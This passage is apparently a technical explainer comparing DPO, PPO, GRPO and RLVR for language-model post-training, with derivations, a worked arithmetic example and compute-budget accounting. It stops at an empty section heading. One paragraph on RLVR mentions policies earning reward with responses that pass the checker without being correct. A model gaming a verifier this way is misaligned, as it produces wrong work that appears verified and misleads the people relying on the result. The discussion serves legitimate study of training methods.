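# Comparing DPO, PPO, GRPO and RLVR fairly under a fixed compute budget

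## What DPO, PPO, GRPO and RLVR are, and what differs between them

During pretraining, a language model learns from a very large corpus to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This objective doesn't directly reward correct sums or helpful replies. Post-training comes afterwards and aims to make the model follow preferences or solve tasks. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates good example answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes the classic next step, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and a reinforcement learning algorithm trains the language model to produce answers that the second model predicts people will prefer.

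DPO, PPO, GRPO and RLVR are names for this later stage, or for parts of it. Researchers with limited hardware often want to know which to use, and run a small contest to find out. The difficulty is that the names refer to different sorts of thing. DPO is a loss function for stored comparisons, PPO and GRPO are algorithms for learning from scores, and RLVR describes where the scores come from. Most of the direct evidence on how they compare comes from small open models trained on mathematics, so an arithmetic prompt is a fair example to follow through all of them:

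*A box holds 12 pencils. Mia buys 7 boxes and gives away 15 pencils. How many does she have left?*

The answer is 69. Researchers call the model under training the policy, because it assigns a probability to every possible response. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ made of tokens $y_1, y_2, \ldots$, that probability is the product of the token probabilities, $\pi_\theta(y|x)=\prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. The common goal is

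$$\max_{\theta}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta(y|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big].$$

Here $r(x,y)$ is the reward for giving response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference model, normally a frozen copy of the initial policy. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's own responses, and it measures how far the policy has moved from the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly that movement is penalized. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A learned reward is accurate only near the responses it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a single high-scoring answer.

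### DPO

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) trains on preference pairs, each made up of two responses to the same prompt, with one marked as better. For the pencil prompt, the better response, $y_w$, might compute 84 and subtract 15 to get 69, while the worse one, $y_l$, adds 15 and gets 99. DPO is an offline method because both responses exist before training begins and no new ones are sampled during training.

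Rafailov and colleagues derive the loss from the common goal in three moves. They first write down the policy that solves the goal exactly, $\pi^*(y|x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Turning this round expresses the reward through the policy: $r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$. They then put this reward into the Bradley–Terry model, which holds that the chance of preferring $y_w$ to $y_l$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l))$, with $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$. The awkward $Z(x)$ appears in both rewards and cancels, which leaves

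$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right].$$

The average is over the stored pairs. At the first step the policy equals the reference, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log 0.5\approx 0.69$. Suppose $\beta=0.1$ and training has since raised the log-probability of the "69" response by 2 and lowered that of the "99" response by 3. The bracket is then 0.5 and the loss is about 0.47. This pair's weight in the gradient has also fallen from 0.50 to 0.38, because DPO gives the most weight to pairs that the policy still ranks wrongly.

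The loss would also be 0.47 if the correct response had *fallen* by 2 and the wrong one by 7, because the formula uses only the gap between them. In *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, Lambert points to a run with a one-billion-parameter Olmo model in which the gap widened while the preferred response could become less likely. This may be tolerable for chat preferences, but accuracy in arithmetic depends on the correct answer becoming likelier, so a falling loss is weak evidence of progress there.

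DPO can shift probability from the responses in its preference data to responses outside it. *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three possible responses, only two of which are in the preference pair. A policy that gives probability 0.9 to the third response, 0.1 to the preferred one and none to the rejected one still minimizes the DPO loss. PPO could not reach this policy, because the reference model gives the third response no probability. A short training run may never get near this minimum. But the paper also reports an experiment with small networks, trained on eight prompts with eight responses each, in which DPO raised the probability of one response outside the preference data from 0.11 to 0.23.

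### PPO

Schulman, Wolski and colleagues designed PPO for simulated robots and video games (*Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, 2017). It alternates between collecting fresh experience and learning from it. With a language model, the experience consists of rollouts, each of which is one complete response sampled from a model for use in training. PPO is an online method, meaning the rollouts come from the current policy.

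The policy receives the pencil prompt without an answer and produces a response. Something outside the policy, traditionally a learned reward model, scores it. Say the response ends in 69 and scores 1. PPO compares that score with the expected score, which a second network, the value model, estimates. *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) describes the value model as estimating how well an unfinished response will turn out under the current policy. If its estimate at some token was 0.6, the advantage of what followed is $1-0.6=+0.4$. A response that ends in 99 and scores 0 would get $-0.6$ at the same point.

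That subtraction is the simplest case of the general formula:

$$\hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\,\delta_{t+2}+\ldots,\qquad \delta_t=r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t).$$

Here $s_t$ is the prompt plus the tokens so far, $V(s_t)$ is the value model's estimate, $r_t$ is any reward given at token $t$, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are numbers between 0 and 1 that discount later terms. With both at 1 the sum collapses to the final score minus $V(s_t)$. The update then maximizes the clipped objective

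$$L^{\text{CLIP}}=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t|x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t|x,y_{<t})}.$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the token's current probability divided by its probability under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the version of the policy that produced the rollout. It starts at 1 and drifts as PPO makes several updates on the same batch. The clip function limits the ratio to between $1-\varepsilon$ and $1+\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon=0.2$ and an advantage of $+0.4$, the objective stops growing once the token is 1.2 times as likely as before, so the token no longer contributes a gradient that would raise its probability. Taking the minimum of the clipped and unclipped terms makes the rule one-sided. If the advantage is $-0.6$ and the ratio has risen to 1.3, the unclipped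 term, $-0.78$, is smaller than the clipped one, so the gradient still lowers the token's probability.

Schulman and colleagues tested the clipping rule on seven robot-control tasks with three random seeds each. They scaled scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping with $\varepsilon = 0.2$ averaged 0.82, the KL penalties they tried averaged between 0.62 and 0.74, and the version with neither averaged $-0.39$. The policies were networks with two layers of 64 units, so these results support clipping in general but are weak evidence for any particular $\varepsilon$ in a language model.

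PPO for language models also needs a KL penalty, usually included in the reward. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, subtracts this penalty from the reward at every token. The value model therefore has to predict future penalties as well as the final score. A full setup has four networks: the policy, the reference model, the value model and the reward model.

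### GRPO

Group Relative Policy Optimization drops the value model and gets its expectation from other answers to the same prompt. The policy samples a group of $G$ rollouts for the pencil problem, a scorer gives them rewards $r_1,\ldots,r_G$, and each rollout's advantage is

$$\hat A_i=\frac{r_i-\mathrm{mean}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\ldots,r_G)}.$$

If two of eight rollouts end in 69 and score 1 while the other six score 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct rollout gets $+1.73$ and each wrong one $-0.58$. If seven were right, each would get only $+0.38$ and the one wrong rollout $-2.65$. Rollouts with the rarer outcome therefore move the policy most. If all eight are right, or all eight wrong, every advantage is zero, and as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) notes, the prompt then contributes no gradient except through the KL term. PPO, by contrast,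 can still learn when every rollout fails, because the advantages are negative if the value model predicted some success.

*DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives token $t$ of rollout $i$ the objective

$$J_{i,t}=\min\big(\rho_{i,t}\hat A_i,\;\mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},1-\varepsilon,1+\varepsilon)\hat A_i\big)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big[\pi_\theta\|\pi_{\text{ref}}\big],$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's ratio for that token. GRPO averages $J_{i,t}$ over the tokens of each rollout, which divides by the rollout's length, then over the $G$ rollouts in the group and over prompts, and maximizes the result. The KL penalty now sits in the loss and no longer in the reward. The paper estimates it token by token as $u-\log u-1$ with $u=\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi_\theta$, which is never negative.

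GRPO shares much of its method with PPO. Lv, Zuo and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Unified View of Large Language Model Post-Training*, split the gradient of many post-training methods into four interchangeable parts, and under this scheme PPO and GRPO differ only in the advantage. The clip, which both methods share, may also have no effect in some training runs. DeepSeekMath made only one update after each round of sampling, when every ratio equals 1, so the clip could not have changed that update.

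With one score per response, however, GRPO gives every token of a rollout the same advantage. In the response that computes $12\times 7=84$ correctly and then adds 15, the correct "84" gets the same $-0.58$ as the mistaken plus sign. A good value model's estimate would drop sharply at the plus sign, and with $\lambda$ well below 1, most of the negative advantage would fall there. Whether a value model can become that accurate within a small training budget has to be tested. GRPO also needs enough rollouts per prompt to make their mean score informative. DeepSeekMath sampled 64, and *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, reports that GRPO usually uses far more rollouts per prompt than PPO.

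### RLVR

The fourth name came with *Tulu 3* (2024), the report on an open post-training recipe. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards keeps the common goal above and replaces the learned reward model with a checker, a program that decides whether a response is correct:

$$v(x,y)=\begin{cases}\alpha & \text{if the response is correct}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The Tulu team set $\alpha=10$. For grade-school word problems like the pencil one, their checker extracts the last number in the response and compares it with the stored answer. For code, a unit test serves as the checker.

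This definition of RLVR specifies the source of the reward but not how to update the policy, so the reward source and the optimizer can vary independently. The Tulu team used PPO. DeepSeekMath was trained with GRPO, but a learned reward model scored its rollouts, so the first use of GRPO was not RLVR in this sense (although a correctness rule had labelled the reward model's training data). *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) credits GRPO with bringing its model closer to human preferences, which no answer-matching program can check. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) describes RLVR as a checkable reward optimized with either GRPO or PPO.

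Usage is looser than that. *Adaptive Ability Decomposing for Unlocking Large Reasoning Model Effective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls RLVR "a popular algorithm" and lists GRPO as an example of it, next to two other optimizers. A comparison of "GRPO against RLVR" is not well defined until someone states the rewards used in each arm. An arm is one method with one fixed set of choices, run as one side of a comparison. If the GRPO arm learns from a checker, it is an RLVR arm. If it learns from a reward model while the other arm runs GRPO with a checker, the comparison is between rewards. If it learns from a reward model while the other arm runs PPO with a checker, both the reward and the optimizer differ, and the result cannot separate their effects.

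In *Tulu 3*, RLVR training started from the DPO model, so the results table doesn't compare the two methods from a common starting point. At eight billion parameters, the DPO model scores 84.3% on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, and the RLVR model scores 87.6%. The 3.3-point difference is the gain from adding RLVR after DPO.

Replacing the reward model with a checker removes one source of error. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this RLVR's main advantage and lists only one remaining failure mode, responses that pass the check without being correct. That failure still matters, since a rollout on the pencil problem that reaches 69 through two errors that cancel earns full reward. The Tulu team found that when they lowered $\beta$ and let the policy move further, its average score across all their evaluations usually dropped.

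The size of the reward matters more to PPO than to GRPO. *Credit Where It is Due* (2026) uses rewards of $+1$ for a correct answer and $-1$ for a wrong one, while the Tulu team used 10 and 0. GRPO's normalization turns both schemes into identical advantages. PPO subtracts the KL penalty from the checker's reward, so raising the reward for a correct answer from 1 to 10 makes the penalty ten times weaker relative to that reward. The same $\beta$ therefore does not constrain a PPO arm and a GRPO arm equally.

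### The separate choices behind each name

The table breaks the four methods into choices that a researcher could in principle make separately. The entries show the usual form of each method.

| Choice | DPO | PPO | GRPO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of responses | Stored pairs, from the starting model or other models | Rollouts from the current policy | A group of rollouts per prompt from the current policy | Rollouts; the optimizer sets how many |
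| Form of feedback | Which of two responses is better | A score for each response, from a reward model or checker | A score for each response, from a reward model or checker | A checker's verdict |
| Baseline | None; each response has its partner for comparison | The value model's estimate | The group's mean score | Set by the optimizer |
| Use of wrong answers | Only as the rejected half of a pair | Less likely if the score falls short of the estimate | Less likely if the group also holds a better answer | Set by the optimizer |
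| Models besides the policy | Reference | Reference and value model, plus a reward model unless a checker scores | Reference, plus a reward model unless a checker scores | No reward model; the rest set by the optimizer |

A small comparison is most likely to contain a DPO arm and a GRPO arm. The DPO arm trains on a public set of preference pairs, and Lambert observes that the judgments in such sets now come mostly from a strong model. The responses may also come from other models. For Olmo 3, a recent open model, the preferred responses came from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the rejected ones from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The GRPO arm samples eight or more of its own attempts at each mathematics problem, and a checker marks them. The two arms differ in the first four rows and match only in the last, since both need just a reference model. They probably also differ in their prompts,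 in how many responses they see per prompt and in how much compute each training step takes. If the GRPO arm wins on a mathematics test, the reason could be fresh rollouts, exact marking, the group baseline, or that it trained on mathematics while the DPO arm trained on chat preferences.

Some of these gaps are easy to narrow. A checker can label preference pairs, as in DeepSeekMath, which built its DPO arm from right and wrong answers sampled from the starting model. This matches the feedback and the prompts, but the DPO arm is still offline. Xu and colleagues also examine iterative DPO, which uses more than one round of pairs. If each round samples from the latest policy, much of the difference in the first row disappears too. PPO and GRPO with the same checker are already closer to each other. They differ in the baseline, the value model that supplies it, where the KL penalty is applied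 and usually the number of rollouts per prompt.

A comparison of these methods can address either of two questions. The recipe question is which complete recipe to use, given certain hardware, data and a goal. Each arm keeps its customary choices, so the arms may differ in every respect, and the result applies only to each recipe as a whole. The ingredient question is what one choice contributes, for instance whether a learned value model improves on a group mean enough to justify the memory it uses. Answering it requires two arms that match in everything else, which makes the experiment harder to build than a comparison of recipes. A researcher who finds that GRPO with a checker beats DPO on public pairs has answered the recipe question and may reasonably act on it, but does not yet know whether DPO would have lost with pairs made from the same problems using the same checker.

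## What to hold equal: steps, examples, samples, computation or time

A fair comparison stops both arms at a common limit. That limit can be a number of optimizer steps, prompts, rollouts, tokens, arithmetic operations, GPU-hours or dollars. These rarely coincide, because DPO, PPO and GRPO do different amounts of work for each prompt, and arms that match on one count can differ fivefold on another. A researcher therefore has to decide which resource is scarce for whoever will use the result, and hold that one equal. (Stopping each arm at the same KL divergence is also possible, but it equalizes how far the policies have moved and not what they cost.)

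### Optimizer steps

An optimizer step is one update of the model's weights from one batch. Steps are the easiest limit to impose because most training scripts already have a setting for them, but the amount of work per step varies. With 64 pairs in a batch, a DPO step trains on 128 stored responses. A GRPO step with 64 prompts and eight rollouts per prompt samples 512 new responses and trains on all of them. Holding steps equal therefore favours GRPO here, because it does more work in each step. The limit suits comparisons where the arms differ only in the loss or the advantage formula and process the same number of responses per batch. Each step then takes about the same compute in both arms, and the score after a given number of steps reflects how much each update achieved.

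In *RLVR without Ineffective Samples*, Mao, Qu and colleagues (2026) describe a case where the step count hides a large difference. They compare GRPO with DAPO, a variant that discards uninformative groups, where the answers are all right or all wrong, and samples more prompts until the batch is full. Their own method, POPO, fills the gaps with informative groups from recent steps and corrects for the slightly older policy that produced them. They trained three-billion-parameter models on Countdown, a game of reaching a target number by arithmetic, and on geometry problems with diagrams.

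| Method | Countdown accuracy | Rollouts | Hours | Geometry accuracy | Rollouts | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 51.6% | 205,000 | 2.8 | 44.9% | 492,000 | 6.8 |
| DAPO | 61.5% | 877,000 | 5.6 | 50.6% | 1,438,000 | 11.2 |
| POPO | 60.4% | 205,000 | 3.2 | 50.0% | 492,000 | 6.8 |

DAPO and POPO perform similarly when plotted against training steps, and both finish well above GRPO. But DAPO needed 4.3 times as many rollouts as POPO on Countdown and 2.9 times as many on geometry. The gap in hours was smaller, at about 1.7 times. On competition mathematics with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both methods averaged 55.1%, but DAPO took 30 hours and POPO took 16.

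DAPO gained ten points over GRPO on Countdown but took twice as long, and the final scores don't show whether GRPO would have caught up with another 2.8 hours. POPO's gain over GRPO doesn't have this weakness, since the two used the same number of steps and rollouts and nearly the same time. The step curves alone hide this difference and make DAPO and POPO look equal. Mao and colleagues openly label DAPO a high-resource baseline.

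### Prompts, pairs, rollouts and tokens

A limit on examples counts the prompts or preference pairs that an arm trains on. It favours methods that get more training out of each example, which again helps GRPO. GRPO samples eight new attempts at the pencil problem, and eight more if the prompt is repeated, while DPO trains on the same two responses on every pass. This is the right limit when examples are scarce, such as when a team has 500 questions with checked answers and plenty of GPU time.

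Methods trained on the same number of examples can take different numbers of steps. In *Overlap, Unique and Conflict*, Hossain and Karmaker (2026) trained models to compare two texts and extract the statements that agree, that conflict, or that appear in only one. They used supervised fine-tuning, DPO and GRPO, each for three passes over the same 16,916 pairs of texts. The batch size was 4 for DPO and 16 for GRPO, so DPO made about 12,700 updates and GRPO about 3,200, if GRPO's batch size counts prompts.

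A limit on rollouts caps the number of sampled responses. DPO samples none during training, so the limit doesn't constrain it unless the responses in its preference pairs also count. The limit favours PPO over GRPO because it ignores the extra computation PPO uses to train a value model. Rollouts are the right thing to hold equal when obtaining or scoring responses takes most of the time or compute, such as when every attempt at a programming task must run through a slow test suite.

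Training tokens are the tokens from which the policy receives gradients. A limit on them counts a 2,000-token response four times as much as a 500-token one, whereas a rollout limit counts both the same. This matters because responses can grow longer during reinforcement learning. Mao and colleagues attribute POPO's slightly longer running time to this. But a token limit doesn't count the computation used by sampling, the reference model or the value model, so it favours PPO most, and it would let DAPO discard rollouts without using any of its budget. It suits arms that draw their responses from the same source and differ only in how they train on them.

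### Counting the arithmetic

Floating-point operations (FLOPs) are single additions or multiplications. Counting them puts sampling, scoring and training on one scale. *Explore with Memory, Learn without It* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) estimates $2N$ FLOPs per token for a forward pass and $6N$ for a training pass, where $N$ is the number of parameters.

The rule comes from counting the operations each layer performs on one token. A layer with weight matrix $W$ turns an input vector $h$ into $Wh$, which takes one multiplication and one addition per weight, or $2N$ operations for a model with $N$ weights. The backward pass uses $g$, the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output, to compute $W^{\top}g$ for the layer below and $gh^{\top}$ for the weight update. Each of these products also takes two operations per weight, so the backward pass takes $4N$ operations and the two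 passes together take $6N$.

The rule ignores the comparisons that attention makes between tokens, which add only a few per cent to 500-token responses from a model of one or two billion parameters but can add a quarter or more at 8,000 tokens. It also ignores the optimizer's own arithmetic, which a training run performs once per step rather than once per token. Two common memory-saving techniques change the constant. LoRA freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices, which removes most of the $gh^{\top}$ work and brings a training pass down to about $4N$. Gradient checkpointing repeats the forward pass to avoid storing its results, which adds $2N$. Chen and colleagues used both for the methods they trained, so the two changes roughly cancel and $6N$ is still about right.

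In this worked example, every model has $N$ parameters and every response has $L$ tokens. The compute count leaves out prompt tokens and any checker. Each rollout contributes to one update, and the sampler saves the token probabilities that PPO and GRPO need for their ratios.

- **A DPO pair** has two responses. The policy trains on both, at $2\times 6NL$, and the reference model scores both, at $2\times 2NL$. The total is $16NL$.
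- **A PPO prompt** has one rollout. Generating it costs $2NL$, and so does each forward pass of the reference, reward and value models. Training the policy and the value model costs $6NL$ each. The total is $20NL$.
- **A GRPO prompt** with eight rollouts costs $2NL$ per rollout to generate, $2NL$ for the reference model and $6NL$ to train. The total is $8\times 10NL=80NL$.

With $N$ at 1.5 billion and $L$ at 500, a budget of $6\times10^{17}$ operations covers 50,000 DPO pairs, 40,000 PPO prompts or 10,000 GRPO prompts. GRPO covers the fewest prompts because it samples many responses to each one. The order changes when compute is counted per response, where DPO uses $8NL$ operations, GRPO $10NL$ and PPO $20NL$. PPO uses the most per response because it trains two models.

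These ratios depend heavily on the settings. If $G$ is the group size and $\mu$ is the number of updates that use each rollout, the compute per prompt is $(8+12\mu)NL$ for PPO and $G(4+6\mu)NL$ for GRPO. The table gives this compute in units of $NL$, changing one setting at a time.

| Change to the worked example | DPO pair | PPO prompt | GRPO prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | 20 | 80 |
| GRPO samples 4 rollouts per prompt | 16 | 20 | 40 |
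| GRPO samples 16 rollouts per prompt | 16 | 20 | 160 |
| Each batch of rollouts serves for 4 updates | 16 | 56 | 224 |
| DPO's reference scores already exist | 12 | 20 | 80 |
| A checker replaces PPO's reward model | 16 | 18 | 80 |
| PPO and GRPO drop the KL penalty and the reference model | 16 | 18 | 64 |

A GRPO prompt can thus take 2.5 to 14 times as much computation as a DPO pair. Caching the reference model's scores helps only DPO, whose stored responses never change and so need scoring only once. Over three passes through the data, this reduces the total for a pair from $48NL$ to $40NL$. PPO and GRPO generate new responses each time and must score each new set. Some training software also recomputes the old policy's token probabilities instead of saving them from the sampler, which adds $2NL$ per rollout and raises the total for a GRPO prompt from $80NL$ to $96NL$.

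If PPO and GRPO both use a checker and sample eight rollouts per prompt, PPO requires $144NL$ FLOPs per prompt and GRPO requires $80NL$. Matching rollouts isolates the effect of the value model but gives PPO 1.8 times the computation. To match FLOPs instead, the researcher would have to give PPO fewer rollouts, and the two methods would no longer train on the same amount of data.

The rule also explains why DAPO took much less than four times as many hours as POPO despite generating four times as many rollouts. The GRPO objective that Mao and colleagues use has no KL term, so a rollout used in training takes $8NL$ of compute, while a discarded one takes only the $2NL$ needed to generate it. If DAPO trained on as many rollouts as POPO, it should use 1.8 times POPO's compute on Countdown and 1.5 times on geometry. The measured ratios in hours are 1.75 and 1.65.

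FLOPs are the right budget when a result has to carry over to other hardware, or when the question is about the methods rather than a particular installation. Compared with a time limit, a FLOP budget favours PPO and GRPO over DPO, because it counts a generated token as a third of a trained one, however long the token takes to generate.

### GPU-hours

A GPU-hour is one GPU in use for one hour, so four GPUs running for ten hours use 40 GPU-hours. Renters pay by the GPU-hour, and it is the right limit for someone with a fixed allocation on a known machine. A GPU-hour limit tends to favour DPO, which does not need to generate text during training.

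Generating a response takes the same $2NL$ operations as scoring a finished one, but it takes much longer. When the reference model scores 500 tokens, they pass through each layer together. A policy generating 500 tokens needs 500 forward passes in a row, because it cannot start on a token until it has the previous one. In *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models*, Besta, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) distinguish work, the total number of operations, from depth, the longest chain of operations that must follow one another. They identify token-by-token generation as the part that dominates elapsed time.

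The delay comes largely from reading the weights from memory. The GPU has to read all of them for every new token, and they take up 3 gigabytes in a 1.5-billion-parameter model at two bytes per weight. An H100, a common data-centre GPU, reads roughly 3 terabytes a second, so each read takes about a millisecond, while the arithmetic for one token would take about three microseconds at the chip's peak rate. Generating hundreds of responses at once uses each read for many tokens, which recovers much of the lost time until most responses have finished and only a few long ones remain.

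Chen and colleagues report both FLOPs and GPU-hours, and the two measures diverge widely. When they drew 24 independent answers to each of 1,409 problems, Olmo-3-7B used 8% more FLOPs than Qwen3-8B but five times the GPU-hours (3.42 against 0.66). On LiveCodeBench, one of the two sets of programming problems, Olmo used about twice the FLOPs and sixteen times the GPU-hours, probably because it wrote much longer answers there. In their training experiments with Olmo, GRPO and the paper's own method, LEAF, both took about 14 GPU-hours, so they would count as equal under a time limit even though GRPO used 43% more FLOPs.

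GPU-hours also depend on the software. Hossain and Karmaker ran supervised fine-tuning and DPO in the TRL library, on one H100 each, and GRPO in a different framework, EasyR1, on several. They estimate 11.0 hours for supervised fine-tuning, 32.6 for DPO and about 80 for GRPO. Supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which shared software and hardware, fit the FLOP rule well. DPO takes $16NL$ FLOPs per pair and supervised fine-tuning takes $6NL$ per response, a ratio of 2.7, while the ratio of their hours is 3.0.

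The GRPO figure is harder to interpret because the paper mentions two to four GPUs in one passage and four in another, and doesn't specify whether the 80 hours are elapsed time or a total over all GPUs. GRPO used 2.5 times as many GPU-hours as DPO if the 80 hours are a total, or five to ten times as many (160 to 320 GPU-hours) if they are elapsed time. The FLOP rule predicts a ratio between four and five, depending on the length of the documents in the prompts. Even exact hours could not show how much of the time was due to GRPO itself and how much to a slow sampler or a poor division of work among the GPUs.

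The uncertainty affects only part of that study's result. Supervised fine-tuning used the least compute and scored highest on all four subtasks, so the choice of budget would not change its first-place ranking. GRPO beat DPO on all four with the 8-billion-parameter model, but it used at least 2.5 times as much GPU time, and it is unknown how DPO would have scored with that much time. Researchers who use GPU-hours can reduce the problem by running every method in the same library on the same type of GPU, with a fast sampler for the online methods, and by publishing FLOPs alongside the hours.

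A researcher can also set two limits and stop at whichever comes first. Chen and colleagues tested how quickly different methods find correct answers, and ended each run after 24 steps or five GPU-hours per benchmark on a single H200. A step here means one graded answer per problem, not an optimizer step. For GRPO with groups of eight, 24 such steps on 500 mathematics problems come to 47 updates of 32 prompts each.

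The time limit in this design keeps a slow arm from using up the whole allocation, but it also means that arms may stop for different reasons. One method, SEED, hit the time limit in two of its three mathematics runs with Olmo, so its scores for those runs come from step 16, while the other methods reached step 24. A report on such an experiment should therefore state which limit stopped each arm.

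Counting only graded answers also leaves out some sampling. At five of the 24 steps, LEAF writes an ungraded draft and then revises it. Partly for this reason, it generated 64 million tokens with Qwen, compared with 38 million for plain repeated sampling. The drafts don't count toward the step limit, but the paper's GPU-hours and FLOPs include them.

### Costs before training starts

None of the budgets above include work done before policy training begins, which may involve sampling responses, paying for labels and training a reward model. The methods differ greatly in how much of this work they need. GRPO with a checker needs only problems and a way to check the answers. DPO needs labelled pairs. Classic PPO needs a reward model, which is trained on labelled pairs.

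The FLOP rule covers some of this. Training a reward model of the same size takes $12NL$ per pair, since it learns from both responses and needs no reference model. Training on 20,000 pairs therefore takes $240{,}000NL$. The example budget of $6\times10^{17}$ operations equals $800{,}000NL$, so the reward model would use 30% of it and leave enough for 28,000 PPO prompts instead of 40,000.

DPO pairs can be cheap or very expensive to make. Suppose a researcher samples from the starting model until a checker has found one right and one wrong response. If the model is right with probability $p$, this takes

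$$\frac{1}{p}+\frac{1}{1-p}-1$$

samples on average, at $2NL$ each. For $p=0.25$ that is 4.3 samples, and the full cost of the pair rises from $16NL$ to about $25NL$. For $p=0.02$ it is 50 samples and $116NL$, more than a GRPO prompt with eight rollouts. GRPO would also struggle with such a problem, since all eight rollouts would fail 85% of the time.

Labels from people or from commercial models cost money, which FLOPs don't capture. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026), on training agents with help from a stronger "teacher" model, prices the teacher's calls as

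$$C=p_{\text{in}}(N_{\text{in}}-N_{\text{cache}})+p_{\text{cache}}N_{\text{cache}}+p_{\text{out}}N_{\text{out}}.$$

$N_{\text{in}}$ and $N_{\text{out}}$ count the tokens that the teacher reads and writes, $N_{\text{cache}}$ counts the input tokens that the provider has already processed, and each $p$ is a price per token. The sum includes outputs that the researchers later reject. The paper tracks the tokens kept for training separately, because a dataset that is small after filtering may still have been expensive to produce. In one experiment, calling the teacher only where the student had failed cost an estimated 30% less than calling it everywhere and keeping the successes, with about the same accuracy.

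The same formula gives the cost of using a judge model to label preference pairs. At illustrative prices of \$1 per million input tokens and \$5 per million output tokens, a judge that reads 1,100 tokens and writes 50 for each pair can label 20,000 pairs for \$27. Human labels at 50 cents each would cost \$10,000. A fixed labelling budget suits a team that buys its labels, and it favours GRPO with a checker, which needs no preference labels. But the checker isn't always free, because somebody has to write the reference answers or unit tests.

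Researchers disagree about whether to include this computation in the comparison. The argument for including it is that an offline method can otherwise appear to need almost none. In *How to Train Your LLM Web Agent*, Vattikonda, Ravichandran and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to operate websites, first by imitating a 70-billion-parameter teacher and then, in some runs, with GRPO. They counted the compute for everything the teacher generated, including discarded failed attempts, as part of imitation's total. By this count, imitation followed by GRPO matched the best result of imitation alone with about 6 exaFLOPs instead of 11 (an exaFLOP here is $10^{18}$ operations).

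Under the $2N$ and $6N$ rule, that teacher takes 140 billion operations to generate a token, and the student takes 48 billion to train on it once. Leaving out the teacher's share would make pure imitation appear to need much less computation and would shrink the measured advantage of switching to GRPO. The totals can't be compared directly with those in other papers, because the formula as printed works out to roughly $6N$ for a generated token and $24N$ for a trained one, three to four times the usual constants.

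One argument against counting the computation used to produce offline data is that much of it has already been done. *Reuse your FLOPs* (Setlur, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that earlier training runs and ordinary use of a model often leave behind correct solutions, even to very hard problems. Its method, PrefixRL, gives the policy the start of such a solution and uses reinforcement learning to train it to complete the rest. Someone who already has these solutions, or who downloads a public set of preference pairs, doesn't need to repeat the computation that produced them, so counting it against the offline method would steer that person towards the wrong choice. The paper's main comparison nevertheless includes the computation used to find the solutions, and PrefixRL still reaches the same training reward with half the computation of the strongest competing method.

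Whether to count upstream compute depends on the reader. Someone starting from nothing should count it, along with any tuning runs, while someone who already has the data should leave it out. If the data will serve ten training runs, it is reasonable to count a tenth of that compute toward each. Compute that all arms share, such as pretraining the common starting model, cancels out. With the example budget and a model that solves a quarter of the problems, someone who has to make the pairs can train on about 32,000 of them, compared with 50,000 for someone who already has them.

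## Capping the training data

A subset cap limits how many prompts, preference pairs or labelled examples an arm may train on. Small comparisons often cap every arm at a number such as 1,000 and describe the arms as having the same data. For DPO, 1,000 examples are 1,000 fixed pairs, or 2,000 responses. For PPO and GRPO, 1,000 examples are 1,000 prompts. Over three passes with eight rollouts per prompt, GRPO trains on 24,000 sampled responses, while DPO reuses the same 2,000.

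### Prompts, labels and responses

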